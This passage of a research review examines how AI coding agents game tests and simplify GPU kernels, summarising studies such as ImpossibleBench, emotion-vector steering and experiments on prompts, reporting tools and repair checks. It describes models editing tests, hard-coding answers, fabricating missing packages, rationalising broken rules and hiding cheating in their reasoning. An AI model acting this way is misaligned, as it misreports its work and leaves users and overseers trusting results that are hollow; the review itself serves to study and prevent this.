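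The order of attempts matters too. If the model tries diagnosis three times and then rewriting twice, it produces a correct program 87% of the time, and 44% of those programs are rewrites. A loop could therefore produce simpler code as failures accumulate, even if the model switched methods only because diagnosis wasn't working.

The calculation also assumes that the loop checks speed after every attempt and continues if the program is too slow. If the loop stops at the first correct program and someone measures the speed afterwards, as seems to have happened in CUDABeaver, rewriting succeeds only about 10% of the time (97% × 0.1).

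The most doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent. A model that misunderstands a bug will often misunderstand it again, and Li and colleagues found signs that models were stuck in most failed tasks. In the extreme case, the model can always diagnose one bug in five and never the rest, so its chance of success is 0.2 whether it makes one attempt or five. If the rewrites remain independent, they now succeed more often than diagnosis even with the gate, at 23% against 20%. So a gate removes most of the reward for simplifying, but it can't make a model find a bug it doesn't understand.

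### Tests that no honest solution can pass

Training and prompts might also affect what a model does when it can't pass the tests honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures what models do in that situation by making the tests contradict the task. It includes two versions of each of 103 competition problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real software issues from SWE-bench.

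A one-off version changes one expected value, so that a test requires f(2) = 5 when the specification implies 4. A conflicting version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded any version whose tests passed with the original fix or with unchanged code.

Under the prompt, the model must follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. It can read and edit the tests and gets feedback on up to ten submissions, and any pass counts as cheating.

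Models passed the tests by editing them, recognising their inputs, counting calls so that the same input gave different answers, or changing how values were compared for equality. One GPT-5 program created an error code that compared as equal to any string. None of these methods removes an optimisation or a feature, so the benchmark is evidence of how models respond to pressure to pass tests in general, not of how often they simplify code.

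Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, later ran newer Claude models on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks:

| Model | Cheating rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
| o3 | 49% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 28–30% | Liang and colleagues |
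| Claude Fable 5 | 18% | Liang and colleagues |

The newer models probably cheat less. Liang and colleagues allowed up to 300 messages per run, compared with 50 turns in the original experiment, and a higher limit seems more likely to raise the cheating rate than to lower it. But the type of task matters at least as much as the model. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, where it had no tools.

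The exact rates are uncertain because some of the altered test files don't work. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the benchmark's own changes had broken the test file, for example by making it impossible to import. A model can't pass these tasks without repairing the file, and the repair could be counted as cheating. If Liang and colleagues used the same 348 tasks, Opus 4.8's 29% could be anywhere from 12% to 36% on the tasks with working test files.

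Across all the models, allowing several submissions with feedback instead of one submission raised the cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more likely to cheat after honest attempts fail.

That is plausible, but a model whose tendency to cheat stayed the same would still cheat more often with more chances. The comparison may also understate the effect of feedback, because these agents could use command-line tools to run the tests themselves before submitting.

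### Training that rewards passing tests

The training runs in *Kevin* showed directly that a reward for correct kernels can teach a small model to copy PyTorch. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looked for a broader effect by comparing four pairs of open models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

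The trained model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 43% in settings without code and 301% (roughly fourfold) in coding settings. Two of the three coding settings closely resembled ImpossibleBench, with one wrong unit test and three attempts to pass.

Some of this increase may reflect greater skill, since the researchers note that the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat. The researchers also couldn't tell whether training had rewarded particular exploits or taught a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

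Cheating rates can change sharply from one model version to the next, as we would expect if training matters this much. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports the rate of "violations", one class of unearned pass, among tasks that models appeared to solve on SWE-Bench Pro. The rate fell from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 73% for Claude Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1. These violations may not involve the same tricks as ImpossibleBench, and the figures don't show what the developers changed. But such large drops would be hard to explain by the difficulty of debugging alone.

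Degenerate repair can happen without training. GenProg and Kali removed working features just by trying edits and keeping the ones that passed the tests.

### No acceptable way to report failure

The standard ImpossibleBench prompt tells the model to stop if a test is wrong, but the loop then sends back the failed tests and requires more turns. Zhong and colleagues let the model end the run immediately by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

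Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a similar divide. Giving models an explicit way out sharply reduced exploitation by those from OpenAI and xAI, but made little difference to the others or slightly increased their rates. It worked best in a data-entry task with one missing set of instructions, where the model could skip that item and finish the rest. Exploitation rates in that task fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%.

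These results support the prompt explanation for some models, and a coding agent is in much the same position when a loop keeps returning errors until the tests pass. An exit that lets the model report failure may do less to prevent degenerate repair, though, because it can only help if the model recognises that it is giving something up. A model that considers an untiled kernel a complete success would not use the exit.

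Making the prompt more threatening seems to matter less. In Roth, Samanta and colleagues' *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played text games such as Wordle with access to files that contained the answer or exposed a bug in the rules. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning had only a marginal effect on cheating, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less with higher-stress prompts. Each combination of model, game and prompt type was run only ten times, so small effects could easily have gone unnoticed.

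Harder games did lead to more cheating for most models, but ImpossibleBench found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier. The two results may be compatible. A harder game makes honest success less likely, while the answer file stays just as easy to read. An ImpossibleBench task has no honest solution at any difficulty, so a more complex codebase may only make it harder to find a way to cheat. In both cases, models cheated more when cheating was easy compared with the alternatives, much as the invented calculation would predict.

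### What changes inside a model after repeated failures

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) provides some evidence about the effect of failure itself. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, then identified the pattern of internal activity associated with each emotion.

Researchers tracked the "desperate" pattern while the model tried to write a program that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly tight time limit. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. The pattern strengthened after each failure and spiked when the model reasoned about whether to cheat. The model then identified a mathematical property that all the test lists shared, and wrote a fast program that worked only for lists with that property. The pattern faded once the tests passed.

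To check whether the pattern affected behaviour, the researchers artificially strengthened it across a set of similar tasks. The model cheated more often, and it cheated less often when they strengthened the "calm" pattern instead. This is good evidence that such activity can cause shortcuts, at least in this model. It is weaker evidence of how many shortcuts the activity causes in ordinary use, where the pattern may never become as strong.

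Anthropic says the findings don't show that the model feels anything. They also don't show that it simplifies code under pressure. In the published example, the model made its code less general to make it faster, whereas removing tiling makes code slower but keeps the answer right. The same internal change might encourage both behaviours, but someone would have to test that on a repair task.

This need not conflict with the small effect of threatening prompts in the text games, because a sentence about being replaced may affect a model less than a series of failed tests does.

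### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A direct comparison would start with fast, working kernels, each with one planted bug, and change one condition at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback | Report the running time after each attempt | More repairs keep the optimisation |
| Hard diagnosis | Tell the model where the bug is | Fewer repairs replace the surrounding code |
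| Training | Compare one model before and after training on test results | More repairs remove the optimisation after training |
| No way to report failure | Let the model submit an unfinished repair with an explanation | More reports of failure and fewer unannounced slowdowns |

Reporting the running time would also hint that speed matters, so every version of the prompt should state the speed requirement. Otherwise the experiment couldn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of a clearer task. The comparison before and after training should also account for skill, because a model has to be able to write correct kernels before it can write correct but slow ones.

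If a model is given the bug's location and the running time but still removes the tiling, neither missing feedback nor a failure to find the bug is a good explanation. The model may still be unable to fix the bug, or training may have made it more likely to simplify code. Nobody seems to have compared repairs with and without this information on the same set of kernels.

### Does "gaming" imply intent?

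Technical definitions of "gaming", "hacking" and "cheating" often don't require a model to knowingly do something other than what the user wants, although the words suggest this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as specification gaming if it scores well and the developers or users did not intend it. By that definition, removing an optimisation can be gaming even if the model believes it has finished the job.

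Some models seem to know when they are taking a shortcut that users wouldn't want. Roth and colleagues describe reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules of a game, dismissed legitimate moves and planned to use a shortcut. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an earlier METR investigation in which frontier models hacked their reward in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks and showed awareness that users wouldn't want this.

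Roth and colleagues also point out that a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again in later games. This is weaker evidence of intent, because the standard Wordle prompt didn't forbid reading other files, and a model that thought it was allowed to read them would also keep doing so. The researchers accept that a model might open a file out of curiosity or trigger a planted bug by accident.

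Other cases are hard to classify even with the model's explanation. One ImpossibleBench task was to stop Django, a web framework, from relying on outdated names for its database settings. The altered test expected the outdated name to take priority when both the old and new names were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the old name priority and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Claude Opus 4, which they used as a monitor, accepted the explanation.

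Liang and colleagues show how a harmless habit can produce the same behaviour. Their agents first completed ten routine jobs in which the code was correct and the test was out of date, so updating the test was the right repair. In their notes, the agents often wrote a rule such as updating the test whenever it disagreed with the code. With these notes, Opus 4.8's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's rose only from 18% to 19%.

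Opus 4.8 cheated more because it applied a rule where the rule no longer fitted, which didn't require a new desire to deceive anyone. But it also failed to follow the ImpossibleBench prompt's direct instruction not to exploit the tests.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it is cheating. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, Claude sometimes cheated more while its reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

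Intent is even harder to infer from a degenerate repair, because the user has often never mentioned speed. A model that treats passing the tests as the whole task can return the same untiled kernel as a model that knows the tiling mattered. If the prompt says to keep the tiling, a model that had misread the task should keep it or admit that it couldn't. If the model removes the tiling anyway and reports only that it fixed an indexing bug, misunderstanding becomes a much less convincing explanation.

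## Prompts that forbid the shortcut

The easiest way to keep a model from removing a kernel's tiling is to forbid it in the prompt. Developers of kernel-writing systems already do this, but there is little published evidence of how well it works. Experiments on other coding tasks show that a prohibition usually makes shortcuts less common but doesn't eliminate them. It works best when it names the exact shortcut and the model also has an easy way to stop and report failure.

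### What kernel prompts forbid

*KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that speeds up GPU code through a series of small edits. The editing agent's prompt forbids library fallback with "Do NOT replace Triton computation with PyTorch calls" and directly protects the kernel's tiling with "Do NOT restructure tiling (2D to 1D or vice versa)". The first rule may be redundant, because the agent can submit only the Triton function itself, and code inside a Triton function can't normally call PyTorch operators.

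KernelOPT's prompt for writing new kernels contradicts itself. It first tells the model to keep matrix multiplications and convolutions as ordinary PyTorch calls, because NVIDIA's libraries are faster than hand-written Triton. It then lists "anti-cheating constraints" that require all core computation to happen in Triton and ban `torch.matmul` and `F.conv2d` by name. On a task with a matrix multiplication, the model has to break one of these instructions.

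The instructions about numerical precision also conflict. The planning agent's prompt warns against using TF32, a number format that trades precision for speed, in matrix multiplications, but the editing agent receives a recommendation to use it for some matrix-multiplication kernels. Of the 70 programs the system made clearly faster, 16 used TF32 or another reduced-precision format in a matrix multiplication. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that nothing enforced the precision instructions.

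The paper also compares the full system with five variants, which changed settings such as the number of search rounds and the use of profiling data. None of the variants removed a prohibition, so the effect of the prohibitions is unknown.

*Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes TritorX, which writes Triton versions of PyTorch's operators for Meta's own chips. The prompt in the paper's appendix tells the model not to fall back to the existing PyTorch versions because "this is considered cheating and is NOT allowed". A linter, which checks code without running it, also rejects forbidden calls and sends the model a list of violations.

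TritorX produced kernels that passed every test for 481 of 568 operators. But the linter would have blocked most fallbacks anyway, so this result doesn't show whether the sentence in the prompt made any difference.

A ban on fallback also does not keep code fast. One of the published TritorX kernels multiplies every number in one list by every number in another. It fills each row of the result with a loop that handles one number at a time, although Triton is designed to process whole blocks of numbers together. Hammond and colleagues put correctness and coverage ahead of speed, so this kernel meets their goal. If a model repaired a fast kernel with similar code, it would obey the ban but lose the optimisation.

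### Telling a model to change as little as possible

CuTeGen's debugging guide comes closest to a general "do not simplify" rule because it forbids both unplanned cuBLAS calls and simpler replacement kernels. But no published trial seems to have added or removed such a rule in a code-repair task and measured how much speed or structure the repairs keep.

The nearest comparisons concern instructions to make small edits, like the one that made Gemini 2.5 Pro's repairs more precise in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*.

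Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, compared a simple version of this instruction with a stricter one. They collected faulty programs that seven people had submitted to Codeforces, a programming competition site, along with the fixes those people later made. In the simple prompt, they told the model to change as few lines as possible and warned that it would lose points for changing more. An automatic prompt optimiser then produced the stricter version, which had many more rules, by favouring prompts that led to correct fixes close to the original code.

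The researchers measured how much of the faulty program a fix preserved:

similarity = unchanged lines / (unchanged + deleted + added lines)

They divided the similarity of the model's fix by that of the person's own fix. A ratio of 1 means the model preserved as much of the program as the person did. This table combines the published results for 356 faulty programs, weighting each group by its size.

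| Model | Ratio, simple prompt | Ratio, stricter prompt | Solved, simple prompt | Solved, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.61 | 0.60 | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.81 | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.81 | 0.97 | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 89% | 84% |

With the stricter prompt, three of the four set-ups preserved more of the original code but solved five to eight percentage points fewer problems. Stoica and colleagues suggest that the extra rules may distract the model from the bug. When they asked GPT-5.1 for a new solution without showing it the faulty program, it solved 96% of the problems. This fits the earlier explanation that rewriting code can be easier than repairing it.

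The experiment doesn't show what happens without an instruction to make minimal edits, because both repair prompts included one. It also didn't measure speed, and counting lines is a poor substitute because a model could disable a kernel's tiling by changing the tile width to 1, which would leave nearly every line intact.

### Agents that invent a missing package

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports the closest controlled test of an explicit prohibition. Deployment agents install whatever a software project needs and then run its tests. Matter built small projects that required a package the agents had no legitimate way to get, for example because it was on a company's private server. An agent could make the tests pass only by writing a fake package or changing the tests, and Matter counts both as fabrication.

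A fake package resembles a degenerate repair because the tests pass while the real function is missing. Fabrication also occurred in more realistic code. In one modified open-source project, an agent invented a secret key and then changed the test's expected signature to match.

Matter's rule forbade the agent from getting around a missing package by "writing, stubbing, mocking, vendoring, or reimplementing it yourself". Under the rule, the correct outcome was to report that the environment could not be configured. Matter tested the rule in an existing system called SetupX, using the model Qwen3.5-Plus.

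| Location of the rule | Fabricated without the rule | Fabricated with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 16 of 16 | 15 of 24 |
| Project's contributor guide | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 |

The effect of the rule in the prompt is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005). Eight of the 24 runs with the rule used a longer prompt that was never tested without the rule. Excluding those eight doesn't weaken the result, because 9 of the remaining 16 runs fabricated the package, compared with all 16 runs without the rule.

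Of the nine runs that didn't fabricate, only five correctly refused to continue, while the other four ran out of steps. The rule therefore led to a correct refusal in about one run in five overall.

The difference for the contributor guide could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Many agents never opened the file, which is a practical problem for developers who put their prohibitions there. Matter then showed the file to the agent at the first step, and 9 of 12 runs still fabricated the package when the file contained the rule. When the rule was in the prompt instead, all 12 runs fabricated it. This is a reason not to rely too much on the 15 of 24, which also came from putting the rule in the prompt.

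Some agents broke the rule just after acknowledging it. One wrote that it was not allowed to create a stand-in, tried the private server, and then decided to write the package anyway. It called this "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". Another quoted the rule and concluded that it should report failure, then decided in the same reply that it was only "providing the missing dependency".

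These agents had read the prohibition but reinterpreted their action as something it didn't cover. A model repairing a kernel could do the same by removing tiling and describing the change as a memory access fix. A rule that lists concrete changes makes this harder than a general ban on cheating does, though Matter's rule was already quite specific.

### Wording in ImpossibleBench

Zhong and colleagues tested four prompts on the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. All four contained the instruction "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". The loosest prompt also told the model to pass all the tests, and the second loosest left that out. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with both of these prompts.

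The strictest prompt was the benchmark's standard one, which told models to stop and explain if a test was wrong and forbade bending the code to fit the tests. With this prompt, o3's cheating rate was 33% and GPT-5's was 1%, compared with 92% for GPT-5 under looser wording. Changing the prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original, solvable tasks.

Banning test edits was evidently not enough, because a model could obey the ban and cheat in another way. The strictest prompt banned more kinds of cheating and also told the model what to do instead, but the published comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

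Prompt wording mattered much less on the larger SWE-bench tasks. Replacing a loose prompt with the strict one lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. For GPT-5, the option described earlier to end the run and ask for human help had a much larger effect than the wording.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 also included an evaluation on impossible tasks. Zhong and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not disclose how it built or scored the tasks, so the results are hard to compare with those from ImpossibleBench.

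Roth and colleagues found a similar pattern in text games. They compared prompts that gave only the rules, prompts that told the model to follow those rules, and prompts that explicitly forbade hacking. All five models hacked less as the instructions became stricter, but the explicit ban did not eliminate hacking.

### A short instruction or a detailed policy?

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) compared several kinds of instruction across eight models, using nine competition problems whose tests contained errors or rejected valid answers. A run counted as reward hacking if the model hard-coded an answer or edited the test files.

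| Instructions and tools | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| No instruction | 23.6% |
| Short instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Tool for reporting problems | 15.0% |
| Policy file | 9.7% |
| Policy file and reporting tool | 5.3% |

The short instruction defined reward hacking in general terms and told the model not to complete the task if it couldn't do so honestly. The policy file contained a similar definition and a long list of examples, and the prompt told the model to follow the file. None of the interventions measurably reduced the share of problems the models solved.

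The short instruction's effect varied widely between models, which the average doesn't show. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked in 11 of 45 runs without the instruction and in 22 of 45 with it. Across the other seven models, the number of runs with hacking fell from 74 to 39 of 315. Gomez doesn't establish why Gemini hacked more often, but the result is a good reason to test a prohibition on the model that will receive it.

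One item in the policy applies directly to feature deletion: "Removing functionality that causes errors rather than fixing it." However, Gomez counted only hard-coded answers and edited tests, so the results don't show whether this item prevented any deletions.

Some of the counted hacks were also fairly harmless. In 70 of the 193 hacked runs across the four main conditions, which exclude the short instruction, the model edited a test but still submitted a correct solution. The tests were faulty, so a developer might have welcomed some of these edits. The exact percentages may not hold for other tasks, because there were only nine problems and the hack rate without instructions ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% across them.

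### Combining a specific rule with a way to stop

Matter then built a simple setup agent and used it to test Gomez's policy and a prompt adapted from ImpossibleBench. The table shows in how many of 16 runs the agent fabricated a missing package.

| Instructions and tools | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| Gomez's policy file | 16 | 16 |
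| Policy file and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy file with a rule against stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| Policy file with that rule, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| Direct rule and reporting tool, with reports ending the run | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's results show especially clearly that specific wording matters. In Gomez's experiment, the policy file lowered Luna's hacking from 7 of 45 runs to none. The same file had no effect in Matter's experiment, where Luna fabricated the package every time. The policy banned hard-coded outputs and "mock or fake data", but it did not mention replacing a package. After Matter added that to the banned items, Luna fabricated the package in only 3 of 16 runs.

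This probably matters for kernels too. A prompt that forbids cheating, or even PyTorch calls, may not prevent a model from removing the tiling unless the prompt mentions the tiling.

When Matter provided a tool for reporting failure without a rule, neither model used it. The tool helped when combined with a specific prohibition. With the direct rule but no tool, Qwen fabricated the package in 3 of 16 runs and kept trying in the other 13 until it reached the 60-step limit. When Qwen also had the tool, and a report ended the run, it reported failure in 15 of 16 runs and reached the limit in the other.

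The drop from three fabrications to none could be chance (p = 0.11). The clearer benefit was that the agent stopped and explained the problem instead of using up its budget. Matter did not test the direct rule and reporting tool without the automatic stop, so it is unclear how much the stop contributed.

These instructions did not make the agents give up on tasks they could complete. Matter included a third project with no missing package, and the agents set it up correctly in all eight runs of every condition in the table and never reported a false problem.

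The missing-package tasks differ from most repairs because they have no honest solution. If the prompt makes stopping easy, a model might give up too early on a bug that does have one, such as an indexing error in a kernel. Matter's solvable project was apparently easy, so it doesn't show how often an agent would give up on a difficult but fixable bug.

### The same instructions in other systems

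Matter then added the most successful combination to SetupX and to Repo2Run, another existing setup system, running both on Qwen3.5-Plus. Both systems' agents normally request actions as text. Matter also tried native tool calls, the structured format that the simple agent had used. The table again shows fabrications in 16 runs.

| Version | Repo2Run | SetupX |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 15 | 15 |
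| Rule and reporting option added as text | 16 | 7 |
| Rule and reporting option, all actions as tool calls | 13 | 0 |
| Tool calls and the simple agent's prompt | 0 | Not tested |

The same rule therefore worked perfectly in one system and barely worked in another. Repo2Run's original prompt heavily emphasizes passing the tests, and the system repeats the request after every step. The agent stopped fabricating packages only when Matter replaced that prompt and removed the reminder. Matter made both changes together, and the new prompt was also shorter, so any of the three could explain the improvement.

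Without a rule, reducing the pressure to pass the tests did not stop the fabrication. In an earlier comparison, Matter asked the simple agent either to make the tests pass or to report whether they passed. The agent fabricated the package in all 24 runs of each request. The rule may make an agent consider refusing, while repeated demands for passing tests push it back towards the shortcut.

Like Repo2Run, a typical repair loop sends back the failed tests after every attempt. A rule that appears only in the first prompt may have less influence by the fifth attempt. Repeating the rule with each error message would be easy to test, but SetupX resent its prompt at every step and most runs in the first experiment still broke the rule.

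### Prohibitions during training

Forbidding a behaviour in the prompt is less likely to prevent it when training rewards it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on code with four models. The system prompts described three ways to cheat, with wording that ranged from a request to use them to a ban on using them. The bans delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it.

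When prompts banned cheating, the models often hid or disguised it in their written reasoning. In one case, a model recognised the methods as reward hacks but described its own use of them as preventing reward hacking. A ban can therefore make a model's explanation less reliable even when it reduces cheating.

Describing the cheats in order to forbid them might also have taught the models how to cheat. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also learned to cheat in a second experiment whose system prompt didn't mention reward hacking. In that experiment, they had learned about the testing environment from documents they were trained on earlier.

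*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests the opposite approach, inoculation prompting. In its tasks, the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression, but it can also pass by tampering with the check. During training, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt that pointed towards this loophole instead of forbidding it. Two small models then exploited the loophole almost every time. When the researchers removed the sentence for testing, the cheating nearly disappeared.

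The models had apparently learned to cheat only when the prompt invited it. This is encouraging, but the sentence that invited it was an assurance that "the test will pass perfectly". Ordinary repair prompts also mention passing tests, so similar wording might bring the behaviour back.

### When the model can't do what the prompt requires

A model may not be able to follow a prompt that forbids library calls. In *Correct First, Fast Second*, Tsou and Wu (2026) used a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write kernels for 30 KernelBench tasks. Their first agent system told the model to replace PyTorch operators with custom kernels, and for every task its planning steps recommended techniques such as tiling.

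Only a third of the resulting programs compiled, and one of the 30 was correct. The same model solved nine tasks, with one attempt at each, when given the standard KernelBench prompt, which let it choose which operators to replace. In the agent system, it repeatedly used a function argument that doesn't exist and tried the same kind of ambitious kernel on every retry. Error messages helped little because the model couldn't write such a kernel.

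The revised prompt prioritized correctness. Its instructions were to leave matrix multiplications and convolutions to PyTorch and to write custom code only for the less compute-intensive steps around them. The share of correct programs rose from 3% to 30%.

Tsou and Wu had also started generating four candidates per round and keeping the best one. With only one candidate per round, the revised system was again correct on 3% of tasks, so the new prompt alone was not enough to produce this gain. They did not report results for the old prompt with four candidates, so it is unclear how much the wording contributed.

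Another comparison in the same study is somewhat more informative, because the model got one attempt in each case. Adding advice to keep PyTorch's matrix and convolution operators, along with data on the slowest steps, raised the number of correct programs from 9 to 13. The difference is only four tasks, and either addition could have caused it.

Allowing library calls also made the task easier. The correct programs ran on average at 0.97 to 0.99 times PyTorch's speed, depending on the method. The model's correct matrix multiplications matched PyTorch's speed only because they called PyTorch. If the user had needed a custom matrix kernel, those programs would have been library fallbacks, and counting them as successes would have hidden the model's failure to write one.

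For the same reason, banning the shortcut can look harmful when researchers count only correct programs. In the hypothetical example from the previous section, a ban on simple replacements would lower the pass rate from 97% to 67% but raise the share of repairs that are both correct and fast enough from about 10% to 67%.

If the model couldn't diagnose the bug, the same ban would leave it with no way to succeed. The user would then be better off with a clear report of failure, or with a working library version labelled as a temporary substitute. Tsou and Wu's system has an option to return the unchanged PyTorch program when no candidate compiles. They turned it off for their experiments because the benchmark would have counted each of those programs as correct.

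## Repair procedures and checks that reject simplified code

A model may ignore a prompt that forbids simplifying the code, so a repair system can also make it diagnose a bug before editing, or test each repair and reject any that slows the code or bypasses the custom code. No published experiment seems to show that diagnosing first prevents degenerate repairs. The evidence for checks is better, because in one repair system they caught several invalid repairs that would otherwise have counted as successes. But that system had no speed requirement, so it could still accept a repair that removed a kernel's tiling.

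### Diagnosing before editing

If models simplify code partly because rewriting is easier than finding the bug, asking them to diagnose the bug first might help. Several kernel-writing systems do this, but the effect of the diagnosis has not been measured in any of them.

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between separate model roles. When a kernel fails, a diagnoser prescribes a fix and a coder writes it. When the kernel is correct, an adviser suggests ways to make it faster. The loop runs for up to five rounds.

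The experiment covered three models on KernelBench tasks at two levels of difficulty and two input sizes, giving 12 comparisons for each programming language. Between the first and last rounds, the share of correct CUDA kernels rose in 11 of the 12. In TVM IR, a compiler's internal language that is much rarer in public code, the share fell in all 12, in one case from 65% to 35%.

Redko and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' weaker knowledge of TVM IR. The adviser may also have contributed, because an attempt to speed up a correct kernel can break it. Every run of the loop included the diagnoser, so the results don't show whether it helped. The loop improved more kernels than a system that wrote five independent candidates and then a sixth based on all their results, but the diagnoser wasn't the only difference between the two.

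*EGG* (Han, Fan et al., 2026) uses a separate debugging agent that reads the error log, the broken kernel and the PyTorch reference, then returns the most critical issue and a plan for fixing it, each in at most 30 words. The prompt requires a specific cause, such as a missing loop that leaves most of a matrix unprocessed, and rules out vague answers like "Output is wrong". A code agent then writes the repair.

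The published repair prompts don't require either agent to keep the kernel's tiling or speed. The debugging prompt ranks correctness bugs above performance issues. This ranking is reasonable for a broken kernel, but a 30-word plan to replace the tiled loop with a simple one would satisfy the prompt.

In the ablation that came closest to isolating the debugging agent's effect, Han and colleagues removed both that agent and the profiling agent, leaving only the code agent. The average speedup fell from 2.13 to 1.67, and the share of tasks on which the system beat PyTorch fell from 87.6% to 74.0%. The loss of either agent could account for these drops.

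KernelOPT's editing agent has the most explicit procedure. It must state the exact lines that need to change, explain in two or three sentences why the change should improve performance, and make the smallest edit that carries out the plan. Before submitting, it checks that the function's signature is unchanged, that every variable is defined and that every Triton call exists.

Poddar and colleagues wrote this procedure to make working kernels faster, but the agent also uses it when retrying after a failed edit. For bug repair, the explanation would need to connect the changed lines to the wrong output. None of KernelOPT's ablations removed the procedure, so its effect is unknown.

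*MobileKernelBench* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, for phone software, in which a debugger writes suggestions and a coder applies them. It solved 75.3% of tasks, compared with 47.9% when the same model made ten independent attempts. But the system also had tools for searching the code and a separate agent for improving speed, and the researchers did not test it without the debugger.

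### Keeping the best version

A repair loop can return an earlier version instead of the last one it wrote. In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, the system spent ten rounds on a normalisation kernel that originally took 0.409 ms. The seventh version failed to compile, the eighth took 0.06 ms and the tenth took 0.313 ms. Returning the last version would have lost most of the speedup, and stopping at the seventh would have missed the fastest kernel.

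During tuning, EGG replaces its current best candidate only with one that is correct and faster. If the debugging agent fixes a failed candidate by removing its tiling, the resulting slow code will normally not replace the saved version.

This rule works less well at the start, when there may be no fast version to protect. EGG therefore writes two initial kernels and tries to improve both before choosing one. For a 3D convolution task, PyTorch took 20.78 ms and the initial kernels took 29.62 ms and 76.04 ms. Restructuring reduced the slower kernel's time to 12.38 ms, and further tuning reduced it to 9.20 ms. A performance gate of 0.7 on the initial versions would have rejected the one that led to the fastest result. A strict gate is better applied to the final repair, provided the loop keeps working on slow versions until then.

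KernelOPT also compares new code with the current version. When it replaces a kernel inside a larger model, it accepts the change only if:

new running time ≤ 1.03 × current running time

This could catch the fused kernel described earlier, which lost two thirds of its speed but still matched PyTorch. However, KernelOPT times the whole model, which can hide a large slowdown in a small kernel. Suppose a repair makes a kernel take 7.5 times as long, as in the untiled example. If the original kernel accounted for 0.4% of the model's running time, the model would take only 2.6% longer and the repair would pass.

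Small slowdowns can also compound, so ten changes that each add 3% to a program's runtime make it 34% slower. KernelOPT limits this with a final comparison against PyTorch's compiler.

Poddar and colleagues tested the system without the check on each replacement. On a sample of 50 tasks, the full system produced clearly faster programs for 19, while the version without the check did so for only 3. Something other than the intended changes may have caused much of this drop, because all five altered versions produced clearly faster programs for only 3 to 5 tasks. One of them was supposed to turn off the memory of earlier attempts but kept every entry because of a coding error, and it still produced clearly faster programs for only 4.

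A check also has to control which file the user receives. In three KernelOPT runs, the log recorded a return to the baseline, but the saved program still contained the generated kernel. In one of these runs, the generated program was slower than the baseline, taking 2.668 ms compared with 2.466 ms.

### The AscendC Debug-Agent

*Don't Regenerate, Debug* reports the most detailed test of a complete repair procedure. Its Debug-Agent repairs kernels written in AscendC, Huawei's programming language for its Ascend AI chips. The researchers started with 27 "near-miss" kernels written by CANNBot, Huawei's kernel-writing agent. These kernels compiled and ran but gave wrong numerical results.

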